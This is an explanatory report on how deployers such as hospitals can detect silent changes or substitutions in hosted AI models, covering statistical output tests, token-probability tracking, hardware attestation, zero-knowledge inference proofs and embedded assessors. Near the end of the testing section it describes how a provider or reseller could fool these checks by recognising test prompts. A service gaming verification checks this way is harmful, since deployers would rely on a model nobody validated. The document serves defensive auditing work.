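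Slow validation leaves less time to use each model, even when it finishes on time. Suppose a provider guarantees each model for 365 days from release. A hospital that starts testing on release day and takes 120 days can count on using the model for only 245 days, and it must spend almost half of those validating the next one. If it cut validation to 45 days by keeping its test cases up to date and automating the comparisons, it could count on 320 days of use and would spend only about 14% of them validating the next model. It could also start validating a replacement on the day a 60-day retirement notice arrived and finish 15 days before the old model was retired.

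## Testing from outside whether behavior has changed

The test cases that help a hospital choose a replacement model can also show whether the model it already uses has changed. But an unchanged model also gives varying answers, because most models choose each word partly at random and rounding on different machines adds a little more variation. If a model refuses 20 of 1,000 harmless requests in March and 26 in May, the hospital can't tell whether the model has changed without also knowing how much the count would vary if it had stayed the same.

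### How GPT-4 changed between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. Some of GPT-4's results changed substantially.

| GPT-4's task | March | June |
|---|---:|---:|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that runs as delivered | 52% | 10% |
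| The same code after removing extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Answering opinion survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answering sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |

The study compared separately dated snapshots, so it measured how far an ordinary update could change a model's behavior rather than catching a silent update. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was improving, though some headline writers asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. GPT-3.5's score on the prime numbers, for instance, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

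AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the study showed a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability. The study's first version tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot called almost every number prime and the June snapshot called almost every number composite, so the critics concluded that neither snapshot was actually checking whether the numbers were prime.

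A later version of the study included 500 composites, and the March snapshot still did much better than the June one. This is compatible with the critics' result, because the critics had left out composites with small factors and Chen and colleagues had not. About two-thirds of the composites in the study's range, 1,000 to 20,000, end in an even digit or a 5, which makes them easy to identify as composite. The March snapshot got 70% of the composites right, so it may have identified little more than these easy ones. The June snapshot had also mostly stopped working through the problem when asked to think step by step, and the average length of an answer fell from 638 characters to 4.

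The fall in runnable code was also misleading, because the June snapshot wrapped its programs in marks that format code for a chat window but stop it from running. Without the marks, more of its programs were correct than in March. A deployer whose software ran the code directly would still have seen most of it fail after switching snapshots. But an engineer could have fixed that with a line of code that strips the marks, whereas a real loss of programming ability would have been much harder to repair.

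Chen and colleagues also ran the same snapshot twice to see how much its answers varied by chance, and every deployer should do the same. On the survey questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Two runs of the March snapshot disagreed on 2.8% of the questions and two runs of the June snapshot on 7.0%, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%. Other differences in the study are less certain. GPT-4's score on 340 medical licensing questions fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, a difference of about 15 questions. If the scores had come from two separate sets of 340 questions, chance could easily have produced that gap.

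### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a formal test that needs nothing but ordinary answers. The tester chooses about 25 prompts and collects 10 answers to each from two sources. These can be a host and a trusted copy of the model, or the same API on two dates. The tester then measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character. If *A* is the average similarity between two older answers, *B* between two newer ones, and *C* between an older and a newer one, the distance between the samples is

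*A* + *B* − 2*C*.

If the model hasn't changed, new answers resemble old ones as much as the old ones resemble each other, so the distance is close to zero. If two answers from the same sample match at 90 positions on average, but an old and a new answer match at only 80, the distance is 90 + 90 − (2 × 80) = 20.

To find out whether a distance of 20 is large, the tester shuffles the old and new answers together, splits them at random into two piles that differ only by luck, and calculates the distance between the piles. The tester repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If 10 of the 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 20 or more, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that luck would produce a distance this large about 1% of the time. The tester reports a change when the p-value is below a level chosen beforehand, often 5%. That level is also the false-alarm rate when nothing has changed. The test's power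 is the chance that it detects a real change of a given size.

In simulations with open models, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text). It detected a swap to a different model almost every time, but only about 75% of the time for some pairs within Meta's Llama family. Gao and colleagues also trained a model further on programming examples and could often detect the change from how it continued Wikipedia articles, so a test doesn't always have to cover the subject on which the model was retrained.

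In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model at a particular host, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Each audit cost less than $1. Every endpoint at Together AI passed. Liang disclosed that he had co-founded the company, but the test's code is public, so anyone can repeat the audit.

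A hospital that uses a closed model can't get a trusted copy, so it should save a large set of answers on the day it approves the model.

### Checking a host against published weights

For an open-weight model, a hospital can rent a machine for an afternoon, run the published weights itself and compare the answers with the host's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends 100 everyday prompts to the host, once each, and has the local copy answer each prompt 100 times. The local copy then scores every answer by how far down its list of likely next words the answer's words tend to be. If the host runs the same model, its score on each prompt is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores. Its positions over the 100 prompts should therefore be spread evenly, and a standard statistical test shows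 whether they bunch up more than chance would explain.

The rank test reliably detected hidden instructions that switch off a model's safeguards, and it also detected extra training on 500 examples. But neither it nor Gao and colleagues' test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models in the study, so a host that saved money with such mild quantization would probably escape notice. When Zhu and colleagues checked real hosts, both tests flagged a Llama model at two of them, Nebius and Novita, in more than 90% of trials.

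Honest hosts also run the same model in different ways. One may choose another temperature, and another may discourage the model from repeating itself. In October 2026, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, described a test that allows for such differences but still looks for a host that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. A local copy of the advertised model calculates how surprising each answer is:

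*z* = (*S* − *E*)/*σ*,

where *S* is the total surprise of the answer's words, *E* is the surprise the local copy would expect, and *σ* is the standard deviation. A different temperature affects all the answers together, so the tester first finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall. A substitute model produces individual answers that stay surprising at any temperature. The tester counts the answers with *z* above 3 and compares the total with the highest count that honest settings would normally produce. In one setup, that limit was 5 out of 200.

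Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setup. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges. The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. With long answers from the developer's own platform, it almost never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This is a serious weakness for a deployer worried about updates, because an updated model is usually much closer to its predecessor than to a rival's model.

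Allowing for legitimate differences in settings makes a test less sensitive. When Mei and colleagues adjusted the two older tests to allow for the same range of settings, neither could detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests. A hospital that knows its host's exact settings can allow for less variation, so the older tests should work better for it than this comparison suggests.

*DiFR* (2025) points out that both older tests check whether answers fit a model's overall distribution. They can't establish which model wrote a single answer, such as the summary of one patient's record.

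### Tracking token probabilities

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before choosing one. Some APIs return the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These probabilities contain much more information than the answer itself, since a fall in a token's probability from 60% to 58% usually doesn't change which token is chosen.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use almost the smallest request possible. They send the letter "x", ask for one token and record the logarithms of the probabilities. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so they repeat the request ten times and take an average for each token. They do the same on a later date. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token *i*, the distance over *n* tokens is

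*D* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|)/*n*.

Shuffling the two sets of results again shows whether luck could explain the distance.

The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which one training example slightly adjusts the weights. On 290 altered versions of five small open models, it did much better than Gao and colleagues' test and slightly better than a set of algebra questions. All three had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of training that uses fewer computing resources and changes a model much less. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking every hour for a year would cost 14 cents, while comparing whole answers would cost $146.

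Most APIs don't return the necessary token probabilities. Of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that answered Chauvin and colleagues, only 164 (23%) included them. These covered all the available xAI models, several from OpenAI and many open-weight models. Providers can also remove access that a test depends on. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token checks there, though not on OpenAI's own API.

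Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They had contacted some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, so nobody outside the companies knows how many of the changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues found no suspected changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. OpenAI's system fingerprints changed constantly when Ristea and Mavroudis collected them the following spring, but the systems behind a model name can vary without shifting the output probabilities enough for this test to detect.

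### Five simple questions for a reseller

A relay, a company that resells access to many developers' models, could charge for an expensive model and secretly use a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for this. It uses five questions, each asking the model to pick from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colors. Models pick some options more often than others, and each model has its own pattern.

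For most models, the tester collects 1,000 answers to each question from the developer's official API and 50 to each from the relay. If the official model picked the number 7 in 60% of its answers, a relay serving the same model should return 30 sevens in 50 answers, give or take 7. A count of just 15 would be strong evidence of a different model. A substitute may match the original on colors but not on numbers, so the test calculates a p-value for each of the five questions and combines them in a way that lets one very small value decide the result.

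Miao and colleagues tested 240 pairs of claimed and actual models, drawn from 16 models that included closed ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost less than 5 cents. However, they tested only complete replacements, so the results don't show how well five questions would detect a modest update. A changed system prompt or temperature can also cause an alarm even when the model is the one claimed.

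The table compares what each method requires.

| Method | What the tester needs | Requests to the API per check | Best use |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Comparing samples of answers | Earlier answers or a trusted copy | About 250 | Any hosted model |
| Rank test | The model's weights | 100 | An open-weight model at a host |
| Tracking token probabilities | An API that returns them | 10 | Frequent, cheap checks |
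| API-TAIL | The model's weights | 200 | A host that may substitute some answers |
| Relay test | Answers from a trusted API | 250 | A reseller of closed or open models |

A hospital that buys a closed model directly from its provider can compare samples of answers, or it can ask the relay questions again and compare the results with its own earlier ones. It can track token probabilities only if the provider supplies them.

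### Detecting a change that matters

A sensitive test may report a difference that wouldn't matter to a doctor using the model. When Zhu and colleagues tried Gao and colleagues' test on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, it reported a difference every time. Hugging Face was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test reported a difference only 21% of the time.

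The distance is also only a rough guide to the harm. Gao and colleagues found that, on automatically graded programming problems, distance explained about 39% of the variation in how much two endpoints' accuracy differed. Some endpoints gave very different answers but were almost equally inaccurate, because a problem can have many different wrong answers.

A harmful change is more dangerous when it hardly affects the distance. A model might write exactly as before on nearly every subject but recommend the wrong dose of one drug. A general test would probably miss this, and even the hospital's own cases would reveal it only if they included that drug.

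Chauvin and colleagues therefore suggest using their method as a first check. The cheap test runs often, and an alarm leads to a fuller investigation. A hospital would investigate by running its own cases and measuring outcomes it had chosen in advance, such as wrongful refusals or missed urgent results. It should also run those cases on a fixed schedule, in case the cheap test misses a change.

### How many cases the hospital needs

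Suppose the model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests and the hospital wants to know if that rises to 4%. It tests a separate random sample of requests in each period. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of cases in each period is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, this gives 7.84 × 0.058/0.0004, or about 1,140 cases. The hospital would expect about 23 refusals in the first period and 46 in the second.

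Smaller changes and rarer problems need many more cases:

| Change in the refusal rate | Cases in each period |
|---|---:|
| 2% to 6% | 370 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 |
| 0.2% to 0.4% | 11,700 |

Using the same cases in both periods can reduce the number of cases needed. If the model still refused everything it had refused before, plus another 2% of the cases, about 390 cases would be enough to detect the change. The reduction is smaller if refusals vary randomly from one run to the next.

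A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the model has stayed the same. If the hospital found a refusal rate of 2% in both samples of 1,140, the true rate could still have risen by more than one percentage point. To claim that the model still behaves the same way, the hospital should decide how large a rise it could accept and test enough cases to rule out a larger one.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If the model never changes, a hospital testing every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 of them a year (365 × 0.05). Staff who investigated each one would soon stop taking them seriously.

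One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. If the hospital wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year, it sets each daily test's significance level at 0.05/365, or about 0.014%. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes about 3.81, and the hospital needs about 3,150 cases a day to keep the same power. At an assumed price of 2 cents a request, the yearly cost rises from about $8,300 to $23,000. Testing once a week with the same yearly risk of a false alarm would take about 2,500 cases each time and cost about $2,600 a year, but a fault might go unnoticed for a week or more.

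The hospital could instead keep the 5% level and repeat the test on new cases after each alarm, acting only if the second test also showed a change. This works well only if the original sample is much larger than the daily ones. If the original sample happened to contain unusually few refusals, every later comparison would seem to show a rise in refusals, and the repeat test would tend to confirm the false alarm.

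The problem is worse for hourly checks, which would produce about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint at the 5% level. Chauvin and colleagues avoided this by reporting a change only when the distance was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. This strict rule produces few false alarms but ignores many small changes that the method could otherwise detect.

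### Two cases in which users noticed first

Faults in Claude in August and September 2025 show how long a decline can last before anyone explains it. InfoQ reported that users complained of worse answers, which at first looked like normal variation. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice in which Anthropic said that one bug had degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, with a greater effect from August 29, and that another had affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from August 26 to September 5.

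In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on September 12 that it had found the causes of the drop in Claude's quality. On September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared, it linked to a full technical account. The company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some users had suspected Anthropic of lowering quality to save money. The company replied that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, in a passage Willison quoted in *Anthropic*.

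An outside tester could not have used the rank test or API-TAIL to detect these faults, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. Claude is also not among the models that Chauvin and colleagues name as returning token probabilities. A hospital could have compared samples of answers or run its own cases, but its chance of detecting a fault would have depended on how many requests the fault affected.

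Suppose Sonnet 4 normally made a serious error in 2% of answers, but in 20% of answers to requests that went to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the overall error rate would have been about 4.9%. The hospital could probably have detected that with 620 cases sent during that hour. If only 1% of requests had been misrouted, the overall rate would have been about 2.2%, and the hospital would have needed 99,000 cases in each period.

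A simpler check might have worked better. One of the faults put odd characters into answers or broke the code in them, and ordinary software can look for both in every live answer without a statistical test. If the fault had affected one answer in 1,000, a hospital making 10,000 requests a day would have found about ten damaged answers daily.

Anthropic traced the Claude Code complaints of early 2026 to three changes in the program, not the API, so a customer could have found them only by testing Claude Code itself, and even then might have missed some. The lower default effort would have been the easiest to catch, because a test program can record how long the model works on each task. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and an automated test that runs one task after another never pauses that long. The instruction to keep final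 answers short lowered the score on one of Anthropic's evaluations by only 3%. If a customer's success rate on its own tasks had fallen from 80% to 77%, the customer would have needed to run about 2,900 tasks before the change and another 2,900 after it to detect the difference reliably.

Together, users try far more tasks than formal tests cover, including unusual ones. A hospital should therefore make it easy for staff to report a strange answer along with the date and the request's identifier. But complaints can mislead. In 2023, many people were convinced that GPT-4 had gotten worse. One explanation, according to AI as Normal Technology, was that people notice more of a model's limitations as they use it more. A sudden rise in complaints is a good reason to run the hospital's test cases, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model has changed.

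### What outside tests can miss

Rare failures are hard to detect even with a large budget. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 10,000 and an update doubles that rate. The hospital would need about 235,000 cases in each period to notice, which is more than three weeks of all its requests. It would do better to write extra cases for situations where a mistake could kill someone, such as drug interactions and overdoses. These cases can reveal a serious fault, but they don't show how often it occurs in normal use, and they can't cover a danger that nobody thought of.

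Agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, are also hard to test because a small drop in accuracy at each step adds up over a whole task. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 99.5% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes about 78% of its tasks without a mistake. If its accuracy falls to 99% per step, it completes only 61% without a mistake. A hospital that tested single steps would need about 4,700 cases in each period to detect the drop, and might dismiss a difference of half a percentage point as harmless. If it tested whole tasks, it would need only about 110 in each period, but each could take hours and require a realistic copy of the hospital's systems. Comparing the text of two runs helps little, because an agent can complete the same task correctly in several ways.

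*AgentProv* (2026) addresses part of this problem by comparing how often an agent chooses each tool when it gets the same kinds of requests. This comparison could reveal that an agent now searches the web where it used to consult patients' records, but it doesn't show whether the agent still finishes the job properly.

All these methods are weaker against a provider or host that recognizes the test. Someone who knows that a customer sends the letter "x" every hour can store the old probabilities and return them. A relay can send Miao and colleagues' five questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. Zhu and colleagues' test is harder to spot because it uses everyday prompts, but they did not try it against an opponent who knew how it worked. A hospital can reduce the risk by drawing its test cases from real requests and replacing some of them regularly. It must also check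 that its contract allows such testing, since some providers forbid benchmarking.

Most changes are not meant to deceive, so these precautions will usually be enough. But Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that tunes a changed system to give the old answers to the test questions it expects. Even an unlimited number of requests might not reveal such a change, so a customer would need evidence from inside the provider's machines, such as attestation.

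## Getting proof that the model served is the model tested

A provider can see which files its servers load, so it could give deployers direct evidence of which model is running. It could publish hashes of those files, use hardware that attests to the software it runs, attach a mathematical proof to each answer showing which model produced it, or let outsiders inspect its servers.

### What the evidence has to establish

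Ristea and Mavroudis define a model's name as a stable reference only if it refers to the same configuration throughout the context in which somebody relies on it. If one of a hospital's two sites ran on a different configuration for a single night, the name would no longer meet this definition for the hospital.

Stability also depends on how the name is linked to the configuration. A model snapshot's name currently works like a tag in Git, a system for storing versions of code. Programmers who use Git can refer to a version by its hash or by a tag such as "release-3". Nobody can alter the files without changing the hash, but a tag is stable only if everyone follows the convention of not moving it.

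Claiming that a model is safe means claiming that some configuration passed a test and that the hospital's requests reach that configuration. The methods below support only the second claim. If the test left out dangerous drug interactions, even perfect proof of the model's identity would not show that the model handles them safely.

| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What the deployer checks | Extra computing |
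|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hashes | The provider | That the hashes match those from the test | Almost none |
| Attestation | The chip makers | The chips' signed reports and the signature on each answer | A few percent |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, if the mathematics and the checking program are sound | The proof | About 70 to 95 times the cost of the answer |

### Signed hashes

When a provider evaluates a model, it can calculate a hash of each component and publish the hashes. Each server then recalculates them from the files it loads, adds them to its answers and signs the result with the provider's private key. The hospital checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the hashes with the published ones. The hospital can't calculate a closed model's hashes itself, because it doesn't have the weights, but it can see whether the hashes have changed. Replicate already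 identifies its versions by hash.

It matters which components the proof covers. Suppose a doctor asks a model how much acetaminophen is dangerous for a child who weighs 12 kilograms. In March, the model answers. In May, the provider tightens its safety classifier, which now misclassifies the question as an attempt to poison someone.

| Component | Hash in March | Hash in May |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9f3a | 9f3a |
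| System prompt | 27c1 | 27c1 |
| Safety classifier | 5e08 | b46d |
| Result | A dose and advice on urgent care | A refusal |

A hospital that compared only the weights would conclude that nothing had changed. But a single hash of the entire configuration would change with every minor server update, much as OpenAI's system fingerprints did. Ristea and Mavroudis count a reference as unstable only if it leads to materially different configurations, so a separate hash for each component is more useful. The hospital can then retest after a change to the classifier and ignore a change to the billing software.

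Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. A dishonest provider could run a cheaper model and sign the old hash. But most changes are honest, and if servers calculated hashes automatically, the first answer would reveal a wrong file even if nobody at the company had noticed it. Signed hashes cost so little that a deployer should ask for them even though they don't protect against fraud.

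### Hardware that attests what it loaded

Attestation makes the provider's statement harder to fake. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement that combines an Intel processor with NVIDIA's AI chips. Applied to a hosted model, it could work like this:

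1. At launch, the processor hashes the software it is loading and signs the result with a key that traces back to Intel. The AI chip produces its own report, which traces back to NVIDIA.
2. The software inside the environment loads the weights, system prompt and classifier, and refuses to start if their hashes differ from the ones built into it.
3. It creates a signing key that never leaves the environment. The signed report ties this key to the software.
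4. It uses the key to sign each answer together with the hospital's request.

The hospital checks the manufacturers' signatures, compares the software's hash with the one from the test, and checks the signature on the answer. A router outside the environment could still send the request to another model, but the answer would then lack a valid signature.

Attestation covers only what the software measures. If the classifier runs on another machine, that machine needs its own report. If the attested software downloads new classifier rules every morning, its behavior can change while its hash stays the same. CrowdStrike's sensor changed its behavior in this way when it received new content files. The hospital can't tell from the hash whether the software does this, so someone it trusts has to read the code.

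The hospital also has to trust the chip makers. Song lists their master keys, their firmware and the risk that secrets leak through side effects such as timing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, adds that designers have tended to trade resistance to physical attacks for speed. That tradeoff is sensible against internet hackers, but the hospital wants protection from a company that may own the building where the chips are kept. Ristea and Mavroudis concede that attestation doesn't work against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure. A provider that designed its own chips and signed their reports would come close to having that control.

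The loss of computing performance is small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% drop in throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports a loss of under 7% for an 8-billion-weight Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-weight one. If a hospital paid $6,000 a month for a model and the provider passed on the full cost of an 8% loss, the bill would rise by about $520.

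The engineering is a bigger obstacle. Ristea and Mavroudis say that commercial AI services don't yet have the systems to manage the keys. Song notes that the method works only on particular chips, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A provider that runs one model on several kinds of chip could therefore attest only some of its answers, and a hospital would need a contract that kept its requests on supported chips.

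### Why identical systems can give different answers

Even if attestation shows that two answers came from the same configuration, random word choices and rounding can make them differ. The rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, which can depend on other customers' requests. A server usually processes many requests together in a batch, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that results change with the shape of the batch. A hospital's request may run alone at 3 a.m. but share the chip with 63 others at 10 a.m., and some totals will differ in the last digit. A borderline blood test might therefore be labeled "urgent" or "routine" depending on how busy the server is.

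Deterministic inference removes this variation. The server either adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, or uses only whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. Either way, it can't always use the fastest method for the batch it has. It also makes any random choices from a recorded starting number, called a seed.

With deterministic inference, a hospital could save 200 requests and their answers, resend the requests every night, and compare the new answers with the saved ones character by character. Any difference would show, without a statistical test, that something had changed. Identical answers would be weaker evidence that nothing had changed, because a change might affect only subjects that the 200 requests don't cover.

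Abraham and Bucknall note that a seed reduces random variation within one snapshot, but replaying a request also requires the provider to keep serving that snapshot. Engineers can investigate a mistake much more easily if they can reproduce it, though determinism doesn't make the answers more accurate.

### Proofs that a particular model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that its secret weights produced an answer without revealing them. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights but hides them. After answering a request, it computes a proof from the weights, the request and the answer. The hospital can check the proof with a public program, without needing the weights or a chip maker's signature.

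This is possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than repeating it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes 5,000³ = 125 billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers *x* and test whether

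*A*(*Bx*) = *Cx*,

which takes 3 × 5,000² = 75 million. If the checker works with remainders after division by a prime number near 2 billion, as Solberg's system does, and picks *x* from all the possible remainders, a wrong *C* passes at most about once in 2 billion tries. Modern proof systems use more elaborate checks in the same spirit, so that the checker doesn't need to see the tables at all.

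Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for ordinary use. *DiFR* cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and a model makes one pass for each token it generates. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with researchers at institutions including EPFL and MIT. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026).

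Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. Proving an answer takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing it, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. At 110 tokens a second, a hospital making 10,000 such requests a day would keep slightly more than one H100 busy around the clock and receive 188 gigabytes of proofs daily.

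It could save most of that by asking for proofs of 100 answers chosen at random after they arrive. If a router had secretly sent 5% of requests to a cheaper model, the sample would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

However, Solberg, who developed a rival system, notes that under FlashProve's default policy each proof checks only one token. If the cheaper model would have chosen the same token 80% of the time, proofs would expose only a fifth of the substitutions, and the chance of catching at least one would fall to about 63%. An optional policy covers every token of a reply but applies a looser standard. FlashProve also can't detect whether someone cut a reply short, so a warning at the end could be removed without invalidating the proof.

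An honest provider that served the 16-bit model could still fail some checks, because FlashProve proves a whole-number version of the model. On two sets of text, the two versions' most likely next tokens differed in 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If the same rates held for the hospital's requests, about 7 to 9 of its 100 checks would fail. To avoid this, the provider would have to serve the whole-number version, and the hospital would have to test that version before relying on it.

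### Proving the whole reply, or more of the service

Solberg's system, Sable, also requires the provider to serve a whole-number model, but its proofs cover every token, the stopping rule, and any random choices. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, a proof covering 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one chip and costs 6.4 cents. The whole-number version agrees with the original on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions, though many of the differences may be harmless choices between similar words. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

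Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that proofs of this kind would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 requests, which a hospital making 10,000 a day would reach in two days. Sable therefore suits a host that runs an open model. Anyone can calculate the commitment from the published weights, so the hospital doesn't have to rely on the provider for it.

Other researchers have reduced the computation that proofs require by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a model's calculations, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on the same 7-billion-weight model. The protocol relies on different models producing measurably different internal values, and its proofs must include some of the weights, which a closed provider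 might refuse to reveal.

Song's FlashProve-Next leaves the provider's normal software in place and proves only a random sample of the calculations, allowing for rounding. It also commits the provider to its hidden system prompt, its rule for choosing words and its model's hidden reasoning. If a share *σ* of the work is wrong, *k* random samples all miss it with a probability of

(1 − *σ*)*ᵏ*.

If half the work is wrong, checking 10 samples will fail to catch any of the errors about once in 1,000 times. Song uses 105 samples in each of three groups because a cheating provider could privately generate a huge number of proofs and send only one that passed.

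The default settings guarantee detection only if at least half of the computing or half of the generated tokens break the rules, so a provider could replace 49% of the tokens in every answer and might not be caught. Lowering the limit to 10% would make proofs require about 6.6 times the resources. Song's full demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds of chip time. He hasn't yet finished proving that this faster version keeps the weights secret.

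Version 1 of FlashProve-Next also leaves out external safety classifiers. Song suggests committing to them separately, but until a provider does, a change like the one that blocked the acetaminophen question could go undetected. Attestation is a better near-term choice for most critical services because it costs far less and can include the classifier. Zero-knowledge proofs are more attractive when the deployer has strong reasons to distrust whoever controls the machines.

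Software can be faulty even when the method behind it is sound. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to establish FlashProve's main security properties, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean version and the running program match. A hospital is more at risk from a fault in the program that checks proofs, because it might then accept a false one. The provider is more at risk from a fault in the program that creates proofs, because that could leak the weights.

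### Letting assessors inside

Evaluators with inside access to a company can check things a proof doesn't cover, such as the router's settings, and can ask an engineer why a classifier changed. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

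OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

None of these terms makes anyone responsible for checking that the served model matches the evaluated one. A deployer should assume that nobody is checking this unless an assessor's published scope or report lists this check. Constantin writes that one possible use of FlashProve is to let evaluators confirm that they are testing the model that customers receive.

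Assessors with enough access could check this without new cryptography, by comparing the hashes of the files on live servers with those from the evaluation. But if a wrong configuration ran for 3 days out of 90 and an assessor inspected the servers on 10 random days, the chance of seeing it would be only about 30%. A complete log of what each server had loaded would work much better, provided the company's engineers couldn't edit it.

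Assessors could also make attestation more useful. A hospital that receives a signed hash of closed software doesn't know what the software does. An assessor could read the software, test the model and then sign the same hash. The hospital could then compare the hash attested for each answer with the assessor's record, and would no longer have to rely on the provider to say which system had passed.

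## Agreeing in advance which changes may be made, and how fast

A deployer can use a signed hash to tell that its provider has replaced a safety classifier, but whether the provider was allowed to replace it that day depends on the law and the contract. Medicine, electricity and finance have had rules for suppliers' changes for years, and those rules differ on who decides when a change takes effect.

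### Medical devices: reviewing a change before anyone makes it

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which a manufacturer may want to retrain every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes together with the device. The agency explains these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued in August 2025).

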